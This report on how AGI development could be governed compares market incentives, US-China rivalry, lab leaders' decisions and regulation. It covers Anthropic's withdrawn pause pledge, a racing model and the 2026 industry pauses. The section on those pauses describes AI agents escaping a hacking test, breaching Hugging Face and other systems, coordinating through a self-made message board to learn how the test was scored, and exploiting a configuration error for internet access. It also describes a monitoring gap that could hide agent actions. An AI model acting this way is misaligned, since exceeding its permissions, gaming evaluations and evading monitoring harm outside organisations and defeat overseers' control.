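# Global governance of AGI: markets, military competition, technology elites and international institutions compared

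## What AGI is, who builds it, and four ways it could be governed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A few American and Chinese companies are trying to build it. Four forces influence how they do it: market pressure, military competition between states, the personal decisions of company leaders, and the rules that states agree on. States have tried to restrain other dangerous technologies, including nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, with mixed success. Those attempts are the closest thing to evidence about what could work for AI.

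### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in the level of performance they require. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each use their own definition, but most describe a system that performs valuable tasks at or beyond human level, across a general range and with some autonomy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require performance at least equal to that of the most competent humans. This difference would matter a good deal for a law or treaty that took effect when AGI arrived, and it probably partly explains why a few researchers maintain that AGI is already here while many others expect it within a decade.

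Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across nearly all fields. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of fieldmice. In 2026 the US government also uses the word for advanced AI in general. AGI might lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over part of AI research and help create better systems, which then do even more of the research. If this happened quickly, governments would have little time between AGI and superintelligence. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy.

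By late November 2026, AI systems had surpassed humans in much of mathematics but still fell short at ordinary office work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research institute Epoch AI's combined measure of many tests. The previous high was 169. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) completed an estimated 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Yet when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch's own work, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Forecasters disagree. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5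 Timelines Update*, expect that a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could keep only one, will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than such forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

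The 2027 forecast relies on a 5 November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. OpenAI used a similar measure on its own models and found only a small increase, according to *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026). Both results rest largely on tests with clear right answers, which suit AI better than messy work does. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. So nobody designing rules for AGI can count on knowing how much time is left, and a plan that works only on one side's timeline is risky.

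### Who builds frontier models

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. In the United States the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none stays ahead for long. All three released new flagship models within ten days of one another in November 2026, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and the Chinese company Alibaba launched its Qwen4-Max in between. Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index that month, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Chinese developers more often publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Anyone can then run the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

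All of these companies depend on compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, which comes mainly from specialised chips. Supply is so concentrated that a single producer can affect the world total. Bogaart and colleagues attribute part of the recent growth in global supply to Broadcom, which makes Google's custom chips and doubled its shipments of computing power in one quarter of 2026. About 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10% to China and the remaining 18% or so to all other countries. China is also more exposed than the United States to disruption of the chip supply chain, according to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

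Chips on this scale cost more than the laboratories earn. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion. Their revenues were running at about $81 billion and $70 billion a year. These figures are second-hand and revenue is growing fast, but at the current rate each company's commitments equal roughly eleven years' revenue. A company with commitments that large cannot easily pause for a year. Anthropic also sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, so it now answers to stock-market investors.

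### Four forces

A governance model determines who decides how a technology is developed and used, and what constrains them. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, separates who owns and controls AGI projects from what rules governments impose on them. He lists about a dozen aims a model might serve, including democratic oversight, national security, safety and the fair sharing of benefits, and argues that no model can achieve them all. He adds two practical conditions, that the model must remain stable as AI changes the world and that the people with the power to block or wreck it must have reasons to accept it.

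Market forces are the pressures that customers, investors, rivals, insurers and liability put on what companies build and release. They work partly through price. Anthropic charged a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor, and eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same list price, according to TecAdmin. Anthropic also advertised that the new model's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer legitimate requests, the kind of improvement paying customers ask for. Liability encourages caution, because a company that expects to pay for a harm will spend money to avoid it. For example, the parent company of Mother Jones has sued OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies. If suits like this succeed, AI companies will have to budget for using other people's work in future models.

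Military competition means states developing a technology, or denying it to others, to gain or keep a military advantage. A government that fears its rival is close to a decisive advantage will spend more to move faster, loosen rules that slow its own companies and try to cut off the rival's supplies. The current example is the rivalry between the United States and China. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Beliefs about AI are hard to correct because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, outsiders cannot count it as they count planes or missiles. The result can be a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both hold back but races because it doubts the other will.

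Technology elites are the founders, chief executives, major investors and senior researchers whose personal decisions set the course of frontier laboratories. Some of their authority is formal, as in a company Bostrom sketches where founders and other key parties hold shares with 1,000 votes each and the public buys shares with one. A few people would keep control however widely the profits were spread. Other authority comes from reputation and position. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people. Mother Jones treats that timeline as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. Still, a director who holds that view can press for a delay without any customer demand or legal requirement.

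Multilateral institutions are bodies or treaties through which several states set, monitor or enforce common rules. A state accepts a limit because its rivals accept the same one and because it can check whether they comply. An agreed rule can therefore stop a project that every party would otherwise feel obliged to pursue. With AI, compliance is hard to check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI overlap so closely that inspectors would have to look into a state's economic and military secrets.

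These four are ideal types, and no real arrangement matches any of them exactly. Vaynman and Volpe's proposal, for example, combines several. They suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards (watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols) to make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. States would join out of military fear, and members would agree on the standards without a universal treaty. Companies would join because governments would pay more for compliant products and because staying out would risk losing lucrative markets.

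### Why safety is undersupplied

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who take no part in the decision that causes it. An experiment by Epoch AI gives an example from AI. Software makers often publish security fixes before the fixes reach users. Epoch's researchers asked GLM 5.3, a model with published weights, to use such fixes in the Firefox browser to find the flaws they repaired. Bogaart and colleagues report that in an offline test the model built working attacks on six versions, at about $1,000 each and without human help. The researchers could not get the same result with the Chrome browser. Firefox's more than 200 million users had no say in whether the model's developer should publish it, and the developer does not pay for the attacks.

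Precautions have the same problem in reverse, because most of the benefit goes to outsiders. Suppose a safety test costs *c* and lowers the probability of an accident by *p*, and the accident would do total harm *L*. The world gains from the test whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. A decision-maker who would bear only a share *s* of the harm gains only if *s* × *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. In a hypothetical case, a $100 million test removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion accident. The test is worth $1 billion to the world but only $50 million to a company that would bear 5% of the harm, so the company does not run it. Liability can raise *s*, but only so far, because a court cannot collect more than a company owns.

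The same reasoning applies to states, which bear a larger share of the harm. The United States produces about 26% of world output, by the figures Bostrom uses. If the harm fell in proportion to output, and the US government counted only the harm at home, the test would be worth $260 million to the government, so it would pay the $100 million. It would not pay $500 million for the same test, even though the benefit to the world as a whole would still be well above the cost.

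Rivalry makes matters worse by reducing *p*. Bostrom notes that if one corporation declines to develop a harmful product, another may develop it instead. The careful company then loses the revenue and the harm happens anyway. Formal models of racing teams make this point precise. However, safety is only partly such a good, because customers pay for models that work reliably and keep their data private, and a large enough disaster would also harm the people who run the laboratory.

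Knowledge about risk is also undersupplied. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's November report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the data were proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research, according to Mother Jones. That may well be true. Everyone would benefit from the evidence, but the company that publishes it would put itself at a disadvantage, so it has a reason to withhold it. A rule that binds all laboratories would spread that disadvantage evenly. OpenAI has asked for a rule that would require every laboratory to report publicly how far AI is speeding up its research.

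### Five questions for every case

We can compare arrangements as different as a chemical weapons treaty and a chief executive's decision to delay a product by asking five questions: who decides, what the parties give up by holding back, how they check compliance, who is left out, and how fast the arrangement can act.

In late 2026, companies make most of the decisions about which AI models reach the public. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI chose to sell GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, only to customers it had approved. Anthropic made a similar choice about Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of its top model with fewer safeguards. A government could have made either decision. The obvious answer to who decides can also be wrong, because the person with formal authority may have little real choice.

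A company that holds back loses revenue and may be unable to meet commitments it has already made, while a state risks falling behind a rival. Whether restraint lasts depends largely on how serious these consequences are and whether everyone faces them at once.

Verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement, is still rudimentary for AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce the November report, but their access depended on the company's permission. METR takes no money from the laboratories. It disclosed that one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and said that anyone in that position would now have to step aside. Mother Jones judges that the arrangement falls far short of the independence standards for bank examiners, a comparison Anthropic itself often makes.

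Those left out may be other companies, other states or the public. Bostrom calculates that a nationalised American project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership and influence, even if every American had an equal say in it. Exclusion is unfair, and it also matters for practical reasons, because outsiders who can build their own systems have little reason to respect rules they did not help to write.

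Speed matters because the technology will keep advancing during negotiations. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If that rate held and a treaty took five years to negotiate, quarterly additions would be almost a hundred times as large when it entered into force as when talks began.

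## What market competition did to the laboratories' safety pledges

From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It then withdrew the promise, giving competition as a main reason. Six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their most advanced work anyway, after their models had broken into other organisations' computers. This is probably the best case we have of how market competition affects voluntary restraint, but it is hard to interpret because customers, officials and the companies' own staff all had reasons to want caution in the same few weeks.

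### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Level 1 covered systems that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program, and level 2 covered the chatbots of the time. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model.

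Each level required two kinds of protection. Anthropic had to have containment measures, mainly security against theft of the model's weights, in place before it trained a model of that level. It also needed deployment measures, such as having experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour, before release. The company pledged to pause training or delay the release if its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, describes this pledge as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

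The 2023 policy also anticipated competition. A footnote barred Anthropic from using rivals' dangerous models to justify its own, except in an extreme emergency in which a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how this exception grew. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent measures. The pledge was therefore conditional long before Anthropic dropped it, although many people thought it was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

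The policy did change what Anthropic built. The company says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated its level 3 protections in May 2025 without announcing a pause, but that same month it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eleven other companies eventually adopted similar frameworks.

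### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is large for AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such AI have security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. For its own part, it promises ambitious security research, close monitoring of its internal AI work and published reports on risk. The policy keeps existing protections but drops the general promise to pause.

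Anthropic's main stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, models passed the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. But longer laboratory studies were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. The strictest protections might also be impossible for one company, since RAND judges the highest security standard "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened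 competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic feared a situation in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead. It wrote that this had not yet happened, but it changed the policy because it thought it likely would.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up hard commitments in favour of arguments it found reasonable itself. Williams and Freund were also negative at first. They argue that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger, whereas a report in which a company admits unacceptable risk but defends a release will attract far less attention. They also point out that a company which blames collective action ought to push harder for regulation. They ended up more favourable, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and partly because the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive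 not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive measures. Under the new policy, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, but an outside review is mandatory only for the most capable models, and only when the public version leaves out important information.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. It will also delay to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that all the leading competitors have contained the risk. If a single competitor adopts a better measure at reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it, but won't necessarily delay. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that it would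 "strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments did not cover. This is weaker than the original pledge because it only commits Anthropic to considering a pause, which it was always free to make.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) turns this argument into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. Here *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, to 1, where it finds that victory as bad as a disaster.

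Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader's choice depends on what the second team would do in response:

- If the second team overtakes, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and its expected value is about *s* − *d*.
- If it stays behind, the leader wins and the second team's expected value is *s* × (1 − *e*).
- Overtaking is better when *s* − *d* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* greater than *d*/*e*.

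The leader therefore chooses safety of *d*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. With more safety than that, it would be overtaken by the second team using even less, while reducing safety further would add risk without helping the leader. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5 instead, the second team could win with safety just under 0.3, which is worth more to that team than the 0.25 it expects from staying behind.

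More teams generally make the race more dangerous because they shrink the lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. More information also increases the danger. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of 1/(*n* × *e*), capped at 1, where *e* is enmity. Two such teams with an enmity of 0.5 are therefore completely safe. If they learn both capabilities, the average chance of disaster rises to about 42%, because a team that knows it is narrowly behind can see how small a cut in safety would put it ahead.

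Anthropic's remaining promise to delay while it has a significant lead follows the same logic, since a company with a longer lead can take more precautions. But the model deals with information about capability, while Anthropic's other conditions depend on information about rivals' safety. Publishing safety information could reassure companies that nobody is neglecting safety, so the model is a poor argument against safety reporting.

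Several of the model's assumptions do not fit real companies. The model's race ends with one winner, whereas the leading laboratories keep overtaking one another and all keep earning revenue. Safety only slows a team down in the model, but real customers pay for some kinds of it. The model also assumes that teams cannot make agreements and that no court or government can punish them. These differences make the model too pessimistic. However, it also assumes that every team loses everything in a disaster. A real company might survive an accident that mostly harmed other people, so it could choose even less safety than the formula implies. The direction of each effect is more credible than the numbers.

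### Which promises companies kept

A company can weaken a pledge without openly dropping it, by doing little to carry it out. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which covers the 16 companies that made eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws. Two researchers independently scored each company, using what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

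The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. The worst result was for protecting model weights from theft. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The results section of the paper gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it describes.)

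A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies had agreed to publish information on only one of the eight commitments, and a firm may have good reason not to disclose details of its security. Some low scorers do not mainly develop models. High scores can also mislead. The companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because half of them made no models that generate audio or images and passed automatically.

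All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since these reports also serve as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public safety information with the government, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect insider threats. A company gains little commercially from describing such a programme, because customers cannot see it.

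### The pauses of 2026

The restraint of 2026 began with an accident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test of their hacking abilities and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services that Fortune (2026) does not name. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they set up a message board and communicated through it. METR concluded that their main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta reported comparable escapes, and the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions during its own tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

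On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next model, which had played no part in the July attack. "Critical" is the top level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, and OpenAI slowed Astra's development as the framework required. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. In this training a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and it sometimes learns to cheat. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), restarted it on 28 August.

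Anthropic initially told journalists that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its models had already breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). Both companies partly blamed their training environments (Fortune, 2026).

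OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This pause covered training and internal use of its most capable models and lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws. That same month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its set limits. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached customers in mid-November, so OpenAI's new flagship was perhaps a few weeks late.

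These measures were a real but apparently limited burden. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security caused significant expense and delays to research, and that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. Many research tasks had to wait until OpenAI moved them to safer systems. The pauses stopped training, testing and internal use, but OpenAI kept selling the models that customers were already paying for. The two OpenAI training pauses whose lengths are known lasted 25 days in total.

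The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

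### Why the companies held back

Commercial interest could explain much of this. A company whose models attack other businesses may face lawsuits and lose customers, and an agent that ignores its limits is a defective product even if it poses no danger to the world. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have been ordinary quality control.

Fear of regulation is also a plausible motive. OpenAI told the White House about the Astra delay without being asked, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company that hopes to avoid strict rules or shape future ones has good reason to show officials that it can control itself. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord.

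Some evidence suggests conviction as well. Axios quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the software company Every, as saying that researchers inside the laboratories were worried because the problem was older and more widespread than they had thought. His account is second-hand, and the worried researchers may not be the people who make the decisions.

All three motives would lead a company to pause after a public scandal, so the events of August are weak evidence of which mattered most. Those of September are slightly better evidence. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and there were no reports of serious damage to customers, yet the company stopped work on all its most capable models. Commercial interest alone seems a weak explanation, but fear of regulation remains a strong one because the government was already paying attention.

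Better evidence would come from cases where the motives predict different behaviour. A laboratory acting from conviction should pause after incidents that no outsider knows about, and company records could show whether it did. It should also be willing to hold a model back for months while a competitor takes its customers, which would make commercial interest an unlikely motive. If laboratories showed less restraint whenever new laws became unlikely, fear of regulation would be the better explanation. The strongest evidence of conviction would be a company withdrawing a profitable product before any accident, and none of the 2026 measures went that far.

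### What markets can do for safety

One argument for markets is that customers pay for reliability and privacy. Anthropic found that it could introduce its level 3 protections alone at reasonable cost. Competition also disperses power, because when several companies offer similar models, no single owner controls the technology and customers can leave a supplier they distrust. In the racing model, however, additional teams usually increase the danger, so a government has to decide whether it fears concentrated power or a race more.

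Liability gives companies a financial reason to avoid harming people who are not their customers. Insurance can strengthen this incentive, because an insurer may charge careless companies more or insist on inspections before covering them. Insurance also makes more money available to victims. However, insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and no such records exist for an AI catastrophe.

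Liability is limited by what a company can pay, a problem Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If an accident would do harm *L* but the company has only *A* to lose, a precaution that lowers the probability of the accident by *p* saves the company at most *p* × *A*, however large *L* is. A company with $50 billion in assets that risks a $1 trillion accident faces 5% of the harm, the same share as in the earlier safety test example. Larger damages would change nothing once the company was bankrupt, and in the worst cases there might be no court left to award them.

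Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggests collecting some damages before a catastrophe happens, while the company can still pay. Courts would award extra damages when an AI system caused modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, and companies would have to carry insurance. The Hugging Face attack looks like the sort of case he has in mind. However, judges would have to estimate the probability of disasters that have never happened.

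### Laws that bind companies now

Binding rules could solve the collective action problem that Anthropic describes, because every competitor would have to meet the same requirements. The rules in force in late 2026 mostly require disclosure and risk management. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027.

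The EU's AI Act is stricter. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and it can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed separate duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. The United States has no comparable federal law. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that companies and politicians there use rivalry with China as a reason not to regulate.

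At Anthropic's current revenue of about $81 billion a year, a 3% penalty would be roughly $2.4 billion. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about six and a half minutes of that revenue.

SB 53 also lets the state fine a developer for breaking the promises in its published framework. But the law does not specify how much risk is acceptable or when a developer must pause, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Anthropic now keeps the compliance framework for its legal duties separate from the policy that once contained the pledge to pause.

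## Decisions by laboratory leaders, and their limits

No law specifies when a laboratory must pause, so its leaders decide. Between July and October 2026, many of these leaders said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. Their employees asked the US government in a letter for a way to slow it down, Anthropic's chief executive published a plan, and six companies signed an accord at the White House. Neither the letter nor the accord required anyone to develop AI more slowly.

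### The calls to slow down

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Dario Amodei and two of Amodei's Anthropic co-founders. A day later the letter had 1,224 signatures and both companies had endorsed it, as thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

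The signers wanted the ability to slow down if necessary but took on no duties themselves. They also accepted that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped to shape the wording, so the letter was not a staff revolt.

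Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the danger.

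His plan has three steps:

- Each laboratory gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not cause one. Amodei says parts of the second step need government support because they are legally difficult. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

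Altman agreed with the call and promised that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators, the least demanding of the proposed steps. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back the release of new capabilities instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's alternative would do little about the two dangers Amodei described, which arise inside a laboratory before it releases anything. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a joint slowdown and pointed to his own company's delay of a model, ETV Bharat reported in September 2026. Neither he nor Musk made a specific promise.

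### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company agreed to four layers of control:

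- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for hacking and for biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and accepted that turning the steps into law might later make sense. They set no limit on how capable a model may become or how quickly. So within 17 days of Amodei's essay, his second step had shrunk to a set of audits.

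Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts points out in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to enforce it indirectly. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that this could include laboratories that break a public promise. But a first FTC case of this kind usually ends in an order to change behaviour, with fines only if the company then disobeys. The promises are also vague enough that a company with weak controls and an undemanding auditor could claim to have kept them.

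By early December the companies had agreed on deadlines of 31 December for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for writing their own minimum standards for their controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would also "aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January.

Anthropic had already acted on its own promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six people, with office space, company hardware and internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, although the company can remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model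 architecture. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the content, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. These terms are good by industry standards, but Anthropic redacted METR's November report, and no law requires it to keep the evaluators.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, but he still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. The leading laboratories released flagship models that month, but these were probably well advanced before September, so their release is weak evidence that the calls were insincere. Still, customers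 could not yet see any slowdown.

### Who controls the laboratories

Whether a chief executive can carry out such a promise depends partly on who can dismiss him, which differs considerably among the main American laboratories.

| Laboratory | Who has the votes | Special limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes in its parent, Alphabet | None; Demis Hassabis runs the laboratory for Alphabet |
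| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% | None |
| xAI | Elon Musk holds a majority in its parent, SpaceX | None |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors | Public benefit corporation; a foundation committee can stop a release on safety grounds |
| Anthropic | A trust whose members own no Anthropic shares can choose most of the directors | Public benefit corporation; a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust |

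Page, Brin and Zuckerberg keep control through shares that carry ten votes each. Zuckerberg owns only about an eighth of Meta, but the other shareholders cannot remove him even if they all vote together. He could slow Meta's AI work and keep his position if the share price fell, or ignore a safety warning that every other shareholder took seriously.

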